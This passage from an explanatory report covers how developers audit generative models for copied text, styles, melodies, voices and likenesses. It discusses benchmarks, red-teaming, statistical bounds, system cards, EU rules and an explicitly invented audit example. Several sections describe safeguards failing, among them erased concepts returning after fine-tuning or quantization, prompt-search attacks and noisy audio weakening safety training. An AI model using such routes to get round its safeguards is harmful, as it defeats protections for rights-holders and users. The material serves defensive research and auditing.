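A story can copy a novel's events and characters without copying its sentences or style, as GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* did. Testers can measure this copying more easily than resemblance of style because the events and characters come from one identifiable book.

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models copy events, characters and wording from novels. The researchers used study-guide summaries of 118 copyrighted novels. GPT-4 extracted about 20 key events from each summary, and the researchers listed the characters. They then gave language models the beginning of a story based on one of the events and asked for an original story. Another model checked which of the novel's events appeared in the result. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if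 it named more than three of the novel's characters who weren't in the prompt. To test for word-for-word copying, the researchers gave the models 200 words of a novel and compared the continuation with the novel's next 50 words.

| Model | Word-for-word | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
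| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

MemFree, the filter that blocks strings of protected text, nearly eliminated word-for-word copying but left the copying of events and characters unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo copied fewer words than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters, so a developer who measured only word-for-word copying would have seen an improvement. Chat training reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama 3 70B but increased event copying in some others, such as Mixtral.

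The event counts are less reliable than the character counts. Compared with human judgements, the event checker had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.87, so about a third of the events it reported weren't in the story. Two stories with the same opening may also share events by chance. A developer could estimate how often this happens by running the test on novels published after the model was trained.

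Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, try to score style and plot together. Their system, PSALM, has a language model compare two texts on writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and world-building. The model breaks each of these into narrower questions, such as how formal the vocabulary is, and answers them on a five-level scale. Separate checks look for legally permitted uses such as parody and quotation.

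Extra training on translated historical Dutch literature raised the scores of Llama 3.2 models on all the dimensions related to infringement. An unlearning method then lowered the scores substantially but left detectable traces of the style. The models already had noticeable similarity scores before the extra training, perhaps because literary prose shares common features or because the original training data included some of the works. A developer using such a judge would need to subtract a baseline, for example the scores of unrelated human authors from the same period. Scharrenberg and Sun say legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement.

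### Melody, recording and manner in music

Pieces of music can resemble each other in several ways, and software detects some much better than others. Audio fingerprinting identifies a recording by storing a pattern of its strongest frequencies and when they occur, then looking for the same pattern in new audio. It tolerates background noise, but a new performance of the same song usually has a different fingerprint.

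A program can compare melodies by turning each tune into a list of steps between notes. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins with the steps 0, 7, 0, 2, 0 and −2, counted in semitones (the distance between neighbouring piano keys). The list is the same in any key, so a program can recognize the tune when someone sings it higher. It can also allow for a few changed notes, much as text tests allow edits. Short melodies will produce false matches because many songs share common phrases.

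Neither method can detect a shared genre or vocal manner, because a song can sound like a 1980s ballad or have a particular singer's phrasing without any of the same notes or recorded audio. A developer could train an embedding on recordings labelled by artist, as CSD does for pictures, but it would probably confuse artists of one genre in the same way. This limitation matters for generators that produce whole songs with vocals, such as Suno, which musicians have sued.

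Studies of replication in music generators mostly measure copied material. In 2023, Google researchers tested their generator MusicLM by prompting it with material from its training examples and comparing its output with the originals. They found exact matches for only a tiny fraction of the examples and approximate matches for about 1%. We can infer little from this result about how often the model imitates a musician's style, or how often it copies when prompted with an ordinary description.

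### Should developers test for style at all?

One view is that style belongs to everyone, so developers shouldn't audit it. Artists learn by imitation, and movements exist because many people work in similar ways. Copyright law mostly reflects this view. Even Chakrabarty and colleagues, who favour limits on AI imitation, accept that a thousand people could write romances after reading Barbara Cartland without infringing her copyright. An audit might also give a famous artist control over a style that many others share. Judging by Frochte's results, a developer who blocked pictures that scored close to Shishkin would also block pictures that look like Levitan's.

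Others argue that a model that supplies one living artist's manner on demand harms that artist, even if it copies no particular work. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that people read books while AI companies copy them, and that cheap imitations could take sales from the writers whose work made them possible. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by book authors, the judge accepted that this kind of competition could count as harm, although he ruled for Meta. Some lawyers also think the law may protect more than it seems to. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel's argument that a combination of choices can be protectable even if each choice alone isn't. Scharrenberg and Sun say that substantial similarity under EU law extends to stylistic choices.

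The evidence of harm is incomplete. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many doubted their judgement and feared for their livelihoods. But the readers didn't know which passages came from AI, and the study didn't measure sales. It also compared short passages, and a publishable novel would take considerable human editing.

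The two sides disagree about what developers should do about resemblance of style, but developers can measure the same things under either view. Tests for copied pictures, plots, characters and melodies are useful to both, because neither side defends copying a particular protected work. Developers can also test the effect of an artist's name by generating pictures with and without it, from the same prompt and starting noise, and checking whether the name moves the output closer to that artist's work than to the work of others who share the same tradition and technique. A developer who regards style as common property can ignore the result, while one who wants to protect living artists can use it to decide which names the model should refuse.

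To detect a style that nobody requested, a developer needs prompts that name no artist and a set of human-made works for comparison. Suppose it generates 1,000 fantasy portraits, and an embedding places 150 of them closest to one painter out of 50. To interpret that number, the developer needs to score 1,000 portraits by human artists outside the group of 50. If 140 of those are also closest to the same painter, the embedding is probably biased towards that painter. If only 20 are, the model may be imitating the painter, and people who know the genre should look at the pictures. Even a developer with no objection to imitation might want to fix this, because users who asked for different portraits would keep getting the same style.

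## How are red-teaming and the other tests combined into an audit before release?

A fixed test can only find a likeness to something on its list, such as a book, a character or a set of recorded voices. Red-teamers can find one that nobody listed, because they can notice anyone or anything they recognize. For example, OpenAI had no obvious reason to list its own users among the people GPT-4o might imitate, but people who talked to the model noticed the imitation.

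Red-teaming can find a likeness but doesn't measure how often it occurs, since the testers choose their prompts and follow up whatever looks promising. In documentation for its Copilot assistant, Microsoft defines red-team testing as a way to identify potential risks and treats measuring them as a separate job. An audit needs both, so when a red-teamer finds a likeness, someone has to write many similar prompts and count how often it comes back.

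### Looking for a likeness nobody listed

Generic prompts are a good place to start. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used them to test GPT-4o's image generator for bias. OpenAI generated 20 images for each prompt, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and checked whether they varied. Only 46% of the prompts for a single person produced more than one gender. Testers could use the same method to look for likenesses, though OpenAI didn't. They would request "a friendly wizard" 20 times and see whether the same face recurs. A recurring face may not belong to a real person, but testers can look it up.

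Testers who know they are looking for famous characters will tend to write prompts that hint at them, so it would help to tell some testers only what the product is for and let them use it normally.

Voice products need to be tested in long sessions, because a synthetic voice can drift over time, and with poor audio. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safety training. Testers should therefore use the product on a speakerphone, in a café and with a child talking over it. For text products, a long session might be fifty turns of co-writing a story in which the user gradually supplies the names and setting of an existing novel.

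The testers' countries matter as much as their languages. OpenAI's red team for GPT-4o had just over 100 people from 29 countries, an average of three or four per country. Suppose 30% of the people in one country would recognize a local television presenter in a synthetic voice. A group of three testers from that country has a 66% chance of including at least one person who would recognize the presenter, and a group of ten has a 97% chance. Testers from other countries will probably miss the resemblance.

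Each tester should write down who or what an output reminds them of before discussing it with the others. A second group that hasn't heard the first group's answers can then judge the output.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers generate *n* outputs and find no likeness. The true rate *p* may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

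$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the 3/*n* bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 clean outputs, the bound is 0.03%, which allows up to 3,000 likenesses in 10 million outputs. Lowering the bound to 10 in 10 million would take 3 million clean outputs. If testers find one likeness in the sample, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

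The formula assumes that the testers catch every likeness. If their detector finds only 86% of them, as the best one did in Hoag and colleagues' test, the bound becomes 3/(0.86*n). After 10,000 outputs with no detected likeness, the bound is then about 3,500 likenesses in 10 million outputs.

The bound also assumes that the outputs are independent. Testers could reach 10,000 by running 100 prompts 100 times each, but if each prompt either always or never produces a likeness, they have only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, or 300,000 likenesses in 10 million outputs. Writing more prompts and running each one fewer times is usually better. Splitting the sample also loosens the bound. If the 10,000 outputs cover 20 languages equally, the bound for each language is 0.6%.

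A published failure rate of zero can come from a very small sample. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that prompts designed to produce extremist images got past the safeguards 0.00% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the other percentages in the same category fit a set of 39. With zero failures in 39 tries, the true rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 7%.

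The bound also applies only to prompts like the ones tested. If engineers wrote the prompts, a clean result is weak evidence of what happens when a seven-year-old uses the product.

### What developers have published

Developers often describe their tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The table covers six OpenAI system cards. Three are for GPT-4o, its image generator and Images 2.5. The others are the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on a video generator with sound, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), and the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), on the voice models that succeeded those built on GPT-4o.

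| Product | Red team | What OpenAI measured | Published result on resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o voice, August 2024 | More than 100 outsiders | Whether the output stays in the preset voice | Precision 0.96 and recall 1.0 in English |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Outsiders, no number | Policy violations in thousands of conversations | None |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Outsiders, no number | Policy violations on thousands of prompts | 98.4% of sexual content using a person's likeness blocked |
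| Images 2.0, April 2026 | None described | Policy violations in 3,112 images | None |
| GPT-Live, July 2026 | Staff and outsiders, no number | Unsafe answers to spoken prompts | Voice cloning and impersonation complied with policy by default, no rate |
| Images 2.5, September 2026 | None described | Policy violations in nine categories | None |

OpenAI has rules about resemblance but didn't report how often they fail. The GPT-4o image generator refuses requests to imitate a living artist, and public figures can opt out of having the model depict them. Sora 2 launched with a block on text requests for videos of public figures, and according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*, it also blocks attempts to generate music that imitates living artists or existing works. The image generator's artist rule depends on what the user asks for, so it probably doesn't help a user who gets a living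 artist's style without requesting it.

None of the five cards from 2025 and 2026 includes figures for how often ordinary prompts produce famous characters, logos, songs or passages from books. The Images 2.5 results have a catch-all category that covers fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, but no category for copied works or styles. The GPT-Live red team covered impersonation, speaker identification and distorted audio, in one round before safety training and two afterwards. The card doesn't include a test of whom the preset voices sound like, two years after the Sky dispute. OpenAI may run such tests without publishing them.

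The Images 2.0 card is still a good example of how to report a test. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It counted 685 violations in 3,112 images. The safeguards caught 658 of them and missed 27. Because the card gives these counts, readers can recompute the rates and see how uncertain they are. OpenAI also warns that it chose the prompts to provoke violations, so the numbers don't describe everyday use. The GPT-Live tests have the same limitation. Some of their prompts came from real users who had agreed to share their audio, but OpenAI selected cases that its earlier voice models had handled badly.

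A report should also count wrongly refused requests. When OpenAI let the chat model refuse image requests, in addition to its other filters, the share of red-team conversations with no violation rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, but the share of permitted requests that went through fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. A strict filter for likenesses could also block permitted requests, such as one for a picture of an ordinary plumber.

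The best comparison of other developers comes from outside research. Hoag and colleagues note that Google describes safeguards for celebrities on both prompts and finished images, while only one of the five measures OpenAI lists for DALL·E 3 mentions intellectual property. In their tests, models from the same company had similar refusal rates, so each company may use the same safeguards or policy across its products. However, refusal rates don't show what a company tested before release, and their benchmark doesn't include voices, music or text.

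Microsoft asks its customers to do the testing. It promises to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims over what its AI services produce. To qualify, customers who can configure the safety systems themselves must meet the conditions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. They must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test their product for third-party content, for example by red-teaming, and fix any "significant ongoing reproduction" they find. They must also keep a report and hand it over if someone sues. Microsoft doesn't define "significant" or set a sample size, so a customer could meet the conditions with very limited testing.

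### An invented product, step by step

Suppose a company is about to release Tansy, a kitchen assistant, in six countries. Tansy has a synthetic voice and a cartoon persona, a baker in a striped apron. An image model draws a new picture of the baker for each recipe, about 200,000 times a month. Tansy and its numbers are invented. Each step of the audit is marked as documented practice if a developer has described doing it or requires it of customers, and as a proposal otherwise.

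The company starts by collecting its records of sources and casting (documented practice). OpenAI published such a history for its first ChatGPT voices. Its call for talent on 10 May 2023 brought in over 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team chose 14 actors, and OpenAI eventually selected five, using criteria such as a voice that "feels timeless" and one that inspires trust. OpenAI doesn't mention checking whom the finalists sounded like. Tansy's file should also list every real person mentioned in the casting brief, emails or recording sessions, and every picture the illustrator worked from (proposal). If there is an awkward note such as "a bit like so-and-so, but warmer", it is better to find it before the launch.

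Next, the company builds a reference set (proposal). For the voice, it gathers recordings of 500 well-known people from each of the six countries, including actors, singers, presenters and politicians. It adds the speakers in the voice model's training data and the voices of rival assistants. The company should take legal advice before collecting any recordings, because some places restrict the collection of voiceprints. For the baker, it lists cartoon characters, food mascots and television chefs. It uses the set only to suggest names, because a search this large returns many false matches.

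The automatic search is also a proposal, although researchers have published all the methods it needs. Software ranks the 3,000 well-known people by how close their voices are to Tansy's, and listeners compare the top 20 with Tansy's voice. For the baker, the company generates 5,000 pictures from 5,000 different recipes and has a vision-language model name any character it recognizes. The names help the people who check the results. When Hoag and colleagues' detector correctly found a target, it named the right one 89.6% of the time. If people check every flagged picture and find no real likeness, and the detector's recall is 86%, the upper bound on the rate of resemblance is 0.07%. The baker could therefore still resemble somebody's character in up to about 140 pictures a month.

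A blind panel then listens to Tansy (proposal). The company recruits 300 listeners, 50 in each country, and mixes Tansy's voice with five unrelated ones of the same age, sex and accent. Twelve listeners, all in Ireland, say that Tansy reminds them of a particular radio presenter. Only one Irish listener names the presenter for any of the other voices. The twelve are 24% of the Irish listeners but only 4% of the whole panel, so the company would have missed the resemblance if it had looked only at the overall average. It also shows the pictures to a second panel, and plays the voice alongside the pictures to a third, because a voice and a drawing may together recall a film character even if neither does alone.

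The red team comes next. Testing in several rounds, in many languages and on the finished app is documented practice, but asking testers to look for likenesses in general is a proposal. The company sends the app to 24 people, four per country. Half know what the test is for, and the others are only told to cook with Tansy for two weeks. One tester in Osaka asks for winter recipes and notices that the baker, now in a woolly hat and scarf, looks like the mascot of a local railway that nobody had put on a list.

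The company measures the problem by writing 2,000 different winter requests, and the mascot appears in 46 of the pictures, or 2.3%. If winter recipes account for 1% of Tansy's pictures, that is 46 likenesses a month. The company changes the drawing instructions and tests them on 2,000 new winter requests, because a fix might work only on the prompts it was designed around. It finds no likeness, so the upper bound on the rate is 0.15%, or three pictures a month. It also repeats the 5,000-recipe test in case the new instructions created a different likeness.

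The company wrote its decision rule before running any of these tests (proposal). A voice fails if at least 10% of the listeners in any country name the same person, and do so at least five times as often as for the comparison voices. Tansy's voice fails in Ireland, where 24% of listeners named the same person, against 2% for the comparison voices. The company can cast someone else, ask the presenter for permission or leave the voice out of the Irish version. Good casting records don't change the result, since listeners hear the likeness whether or not anyone intended it. Under a strict rule, an actor could lose work for naturally sounding like somebody more famous. A company that finds this unfair could set a higher threshold, but it should do so before it knows which actor is affected.

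Microsoft requires a written record from its customers, so this part of the audit is documented practice. The record should contain the model version, prompts, sample sizes, reference set, panel questions, failures and fixes. Lawyers may worry that a plaintiff will obtain it and use it to show that the company knew about a likeness. That is a real risk if the company releases the product without fixing the problem, but if it does fix the problem, the record is evidence that it took care.

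Monitoring after release is documented practice too. OpenAI checks GPT-4o's voice while the model is speaking and accepts takedown requests for Sora. Tansy's company opens a complaints address and has people inspect 1,000 randomly chosen pictures each month (proposal). If they find no resemblances in a month, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, or 600 pictures a month. If they find none in a year, the bound falls to 0.025%, or 50 pictures a month, but only if the model hasn't changed. The company therefore restarts the count and repeats the earlier tests whenever it updates the voice or image model.

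### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show its copyright compliance some other way. Meta, Runway and Stability AI aren't on the Commission's list of signatories.

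Under Measure 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also have to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn users about them if the model is open source. These commitments apply whether a company uses the model in its own products or supplies it to others. The measure doesn't require any particular test, sample size or error rate, and what counts as proportionate depends on the size of the company.

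An earlier draft of the EU GPAI Code dealt with the model itself. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* quotes a commitment to "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk that a model memorizes copyrighted training content", where this leads to repeated infringement. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final version has no such measure. A signatory could probably comply by filtering outputs, even if its model would do badly on a prefix test. An audit of what users receive therefore fits the code better than a measurement of what the weights contain. This reasoning is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter.

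Measure 1.4 wouldn't cover most of Tansy's problems. The presenter's voice isn't a copyrighted work, and if the railway mascot was never in the training data, the model didn't reproduce training content. Tansy's company may not be covered either, if it only builds on somebody else's model. Courts decide whether a company complies with copyright law, and following the code doesn't guarantee that it does.

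Measure 1.5 of the code also requires signatories to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically about breaches of the copyright commitments, and to deal with complaints within a reasonable time. These complaints can alert developers to likenesses that no tester recognized, though they come only from people who own copyrights.

Enforcement of the Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers,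 and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing.

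## What do the audits miss?

The invented Tansy audit would miss some things even if a company ran every step well, with large samples and a decision rule written in advance.

### People nobody put on the list

Testers tend to fill a reference set with works they know. To test CopyJudge on particular works, Liu and colleagues chose ten well-known cartoon characters and ten artworks from Wikipedia.

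This bias does limited harm in audits for copied text. Liu and colleagues studied 81 books and found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on the review site Goodreads and the share of its text that their specially trained models reproduced. Models mostly memorize popular books, so it makes sense to check those. But a synthetic voice can sound like someone by coincidence, whether or not that person is famous.

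Suppose an audiobook narrator has 50,000 regular listeners in a country of 60 million. A random panel of 300 people from that country has a 22% chance of including at least one of them, and if one panelist did name the narrator, that answer would look like noise. If the product then gains 10 million users in that country, about 8,300 of them will know the narrator's voice.

A wider software search would need recordings of people like the narrator, and the developer may have no right to use them for this. Illinois, for example, requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a voiceprint. A registry where people enrol their own voices would solve that problem, but only for people who know about it. Pictures are easier to collect, though a search by name will still miss an illustrator whose name appears in few captions.

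### Copies that users don't see

An audit of a product tests what users receive, while an audit of the model tests what its weights can produce, so the two can give different results for the same system.

Liu and colleagues showed this with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published both as a base model and as a chat version. They used the five-word measure that Cooper has criticized as too loose, but applied it the same way at every stage. The base model scored up to 92%, and its longest copied run was 2,680 words. The chat version scored 10.5% to 24.5%. After extra training on Haruki Murakami's novels, it scored 49.7% to 80.3% on books by other authors, so chat training had apparently hidden the copies without deleting them.

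Alternatively, the extra training may only have taught the model to write more like a novelist, which would produce more short matches by chance. Liu and colleagues tested this on three other models, using Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered about as much text as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories raised the score only slightly and produced almost no long runs of matching text. Woolf's prose is also closer to Atwood's than machine-written stories are, so the long runs are better evidence of stored text than the scores.

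Filters can cause the same disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with a recitation code and the title of the book it had been about to quote. A product audit would count those answers as clean. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of the books to compare outputs against. If so, the filter can't catch quotations from books Google has no copy of.

A system can also pass a model audit even though it would fail a product audit. When GPT-4o imitated its users' voices, it copied them from the conversation, so a search of its weights for memorized voices would not have found them.

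The product audit is the right one for people who only use the finished app, as long as the safeguards keep working. In September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told four companies that they could extract long passages of books from the companies' products. Three months later, the same procedure still worked on some of those products. The model audit matters more for people who can download the model or train it further.

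### Changes after the audit

A developer can try to stop an image model from producing a person or character by adjusting its weights, a process called concept erasure. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether erased subjects return after further training. They used seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing 100 celebrities in one experiment and Iron Man in another. They then trained the model on randomly chosen celebrities or characters other than the erased ones. For four of the methods, the table shows how often the model still produced the erased subject when asked for it by name.

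| Erasure method | Celebrities, before further training | Celebrities, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 0% | 10% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 0% | 37% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 10% | 27% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

An audit just after erasure with EraseDiff would have found no trace of the celebrities. In some of the experiments with everyday objects, an erased subject appeared even when the prompt asked for something else. For example, a request for an aeroplane produced a car, which the researchers had erased. This failure is especially relevant to unintended resemblance because the user hasn't asked for the erased subject. It also occurred with UCE, the method that held up best in the table.

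Suriyakumar and colleagues call the further training unrelated, but portraits of other celebrities are closely related to portraits of the erased ones. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then trained it on four photographs of a dog, a more distant subject. The rate at which guns appeared rose from 2% to 24% after erasure with ESD, and from 8% to 10% after erasure with UCE.

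Li and colleagues also tried to make erasure last. They identified 30 attention heads (the parts of the network that connect the prompt to the picture) that change little in later training, and made the erasure without altering them. After the dog training, guns appeared 6% of the time, compared with 34% when the erasure could change any head. Protecting 30 random heads worked just as well on this measure, at 4%. Protecting the selected heads helped more against a program that searches for prompts to bring guns back, which succeeded 16% of the time instead of 42%. Li and colleagues say that no existing method of this kind is guaranteed to hold if someone trains the model on the erased subject. They want developers to treat safety as "a lifecycle property" and test again after each adaptation.

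Compression can also undo a fix. Developers often store each weight with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, a step called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantization alone can restore much of what a language model had unlearned, in one example to about 89%. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. If the compressed model stores weights in steps of 0.1, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.32 to 0.34 still rounds to 0.3. A weight in the middle of its step has to move by more than half a step to round to a different value. The results of an audit on the full-size model may therefore not hold for the compressed model that developers release.

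A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, could also make a model start copying again. In the switchable version of ParaPO, Chen and colleagues trained the model to prefer the original passage whenever the instructions allowed copying. They deliberately kept the model able to copy, so a developer who deleted one line while rewriting the prompt could turn copying back on. Chen and colleagues considered only instructions that discourage copying and instructions that don't, so their results can't show how often an ordinary rewrite would have this effect.

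Developers can repeat their tests after their own updates, but they usually can't test what customers do with a model they have downloaded.

### Scores and the judgements of people and courts

Music allows a direct comparison between similarity scores and legal decisions, because courts have ruled on many pairs of songs. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, collected rulings made between 1915 and 2018 in seven jurisdictions. Courts had found infringement in 18 of the 40. One program put the two melodies in the same key, ignored their rhythm, lined up the notes and calculated

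$$\text{PMI}=100\times\frac{\text{ID}}{(L_1+L_2)/2}$$

Here ID is the number of identical notes and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the melodies. If melodies of 20 and 24 notes have 11 identical notes, the score is 100 × 11/22, or 50%.

With the best threshold, 44.6%, the program's result matched the court's decision in 30 of 40 cases. It failed to flag four of the 18 songs that courts had found infringing and flagged six of the 22 that courts had cleared. Always answering "no infringement" would have been right 22 times. Yuan and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 40 cases, so the program would probably do worse on new ones. A second program, which compared the sound of the recordings, matched the court's decision in 27 cases. Its scores had almost no correlation (0.065) with how similar listeners found the songs.

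People also had trouble. Listeners who heard the recordings agreed with the courts 58% of the time on average, though pooling their answers raised the best result to 83%. Nearly all of them were native Chinese speakers, and most of the songs were American. In an earlier study by the same team, people were almost always right about randomly paired songs but only 50–60% of the time about disputed ones, the kind of pairs that audits need the most help with.

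Some rulings depend on facts that aren't in the music. In *Selle v. Gibb*, a case about the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", the melodies were remarkably similar, but the Bee Gees won because it was extremely unlikely that they had heard the earlier song. A developer can't make that argument if the earlier song is in its training data.

Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, asked 83 people with musical expertise narrower questions. In each of 300 cases, participants heard a reference clip and two others, and chose which of the two better matched the reference in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre, or said that neither did. They agreed with each other most about melody (82% on average) and least about harmony (75%).

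The researchers then compared these answers with four similarity measures. A cover-song detector matched the listeners' answers on melody and harmony, while two embeddings did better on rhythm, voice and timbre, but no measure matched them on everything. In the 120 cases made with the music generator Stable Audio Open, the listeners agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, and the measures mostly failed to match their answers. Batlle-Roca and colleagues attribute this to audible flaws in the generated clips. Results for thirty published examples of suspected copying by AI music generators were much like those for human music.

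Comparisons of pictures and prose use a substitute for the legal judgement. The CopyJudge tests included 4,000 general image pairs that people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5, and Liu and colleagues counted a score of 4 or more as infringement. A program could match those labels perfectly and still disagree with a court. For prose, Scharrenberg and Sun point out that courts also consider whether the new text competes with the old one in the market, which a comparison of two texts can't measure.

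### What a match says about the training data

An audit can't show whether someone's work was in the training data, even when it finds a match, as the CommonCanvas pictures of SpongeBob suggest. Batlle-Roca and colleagues likewise say that a similarity score can't establish whether a music model memorized a song.

Alkhatib and colleagues argue that a developer could forge any training records it offers as proof. Training adjusts the weights using the average correction from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. For a model with one weight, a batch with corrections of 0.2 and 0.4 has the same effect as a batch with corrections of 0.1 and 0.5. A dishonest developer could train on the first batch and record the second. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a theorem that such substitutes exist for whole training runs, to within any margin of error. The theorem assumes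 an unlimited supply of examples to choose from, so it doesn't show that forgery would be easy for a model with billions of weights.

A developer could also show that its weights are close to those of a model trained without the disputed work. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that close weights prove little about behaviour. When they changed the weights of five image classifiers by 2% or less, accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points.

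### Limits on outputs instead

They propose that developers stop trying to prove what a model learned from and instead guarantee a limit on how often it produces unwanted outputs. They suggest, for example, certifying that a system reveals a user's private information at most 1% of the time, or produces infringing or otherwise harmful content at most 5% of the time.

The formal definition uses two groups of requests, those the model should handle normally and those involving material it should avoid. A grading rule decides whether each output succeeds in producing the thing in question. The model must meet two conditions:

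$$P_{\text{normal}}(\text{success})\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad P_{\text{avoid}}(\text{failure})\ge\beta$$

Suppose a drawing app must avoid SpongeBob, and its developer chooses α = 0.05 and β = 0.99. In a month with 100,000 normal requests, the app may fail to draw what the user wanted about 5,000 times. If users also make 2,000 requests that month that would otherwise produce SpongeBob, he may appear in about 20 of the pictures. These are expected numbers, so a particular month could be somewhat worse.

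The developer certifies the limits by testing a sample from each group. By the 3/*n* rule, if none of 300 requests from the second group produced SpongeBob, that would support the 1% limit with 95% confidence. The definition allows any method of meeting the limits, so the developer could retrain the model, add a filter or do both. Anyone with suitable test requests could check the claim without seeing the training data.

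The grade has to measure how successfully the model produces the thing. Alkhatib and colleagues also suggest grading outputs directly for harms such as copyright infringement, but that wouldn't work with a single grade. The two conditions use the grade in opposite directions, so one of them would require the model to produce infringing pictures.

They answer three objections:

- **The law may care about the data.** Data-protection law mainly governs how companies process personal data, so a limit on outputs may not satisfy it. They reply that people want unlearning for other reasons too, and that researchers should work separately on what the weights contain. This largely concedes the point.
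- **Someone has to define the harm in advance.** Comparison with a retrained model seems to avoid this. They reply that the comparison only hides the question of which harm matters, while an explicit grade lets everyone see it.
- **Real requests may differ from the test sample.** The guarantee can fail if they do, especially when people deliberately probe for the avoided material. They accept that this is a real limitation but say that statistical methods designed for changing data can manage it. Those methods usually need some idea of how the requests will change.

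The guarantee doesn't hold in its original form if the developer doesn't know which works or people to avoid. The second condition requires a sample of requests involving them, which the developer can't draw. Worse, a likeness to a narrator the developer doesn't know to avoid would fall under the first condition, where a clear, pleasant reading counts as a success no matter whom it sounds like.

The limit is also an average, even for works on the list. If an app must avoid 200 characters that users request equally often, it can produce two of them every time they are requested and still meet a 1% limit. Certifying each character separately would take 300 requests per character, or 60,000 in all.

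A developer can still estimate how far its safeguards extend beyond the list by building them with 150 of the 200 characters and testing them on the other 50. If the 150 appear in 1% of pictures and the other 50 in 20%, the safeguards depend heavily on the list. The 20% would be a reasonable estimate for other characters of the same kind, but not for a narrator with 50,000 listeners.

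## What have the disputes over voices and likenesses shown?

The people in these disputes are famous enough for strangers to recognize them, unlike the audiobook narrator with 50,000 listeners. Their cases are therefore poor evidence of how common accidental likenesses are, but they show how companies and courts respond once somebody notices one.

### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

In May 2024 many people thought ChatGPT's Sky voice sounded like the virtual assistant that Scarlett Johansson played in the 2013 film *Her*. Some speculated online that OpenAI had built Sky from the film or from other recordings of her. OpenAI answered with a dated account of how it had chosen the voice:

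| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | The casting call goes out |
| June and July 2023 | The chosen actors record in San Francisco |
| 11 September 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speaks to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice |
| About 18 September 2023 | Johansson declines through her agent |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI releases Sky and four other voices |
| 10 May 2024 | Altman asks Johansson's team whether she might reconsider |
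| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4o |
| 15 May 2024 | OpenAI and Johansson's team begin discussing her concerns |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI pauses Sky |

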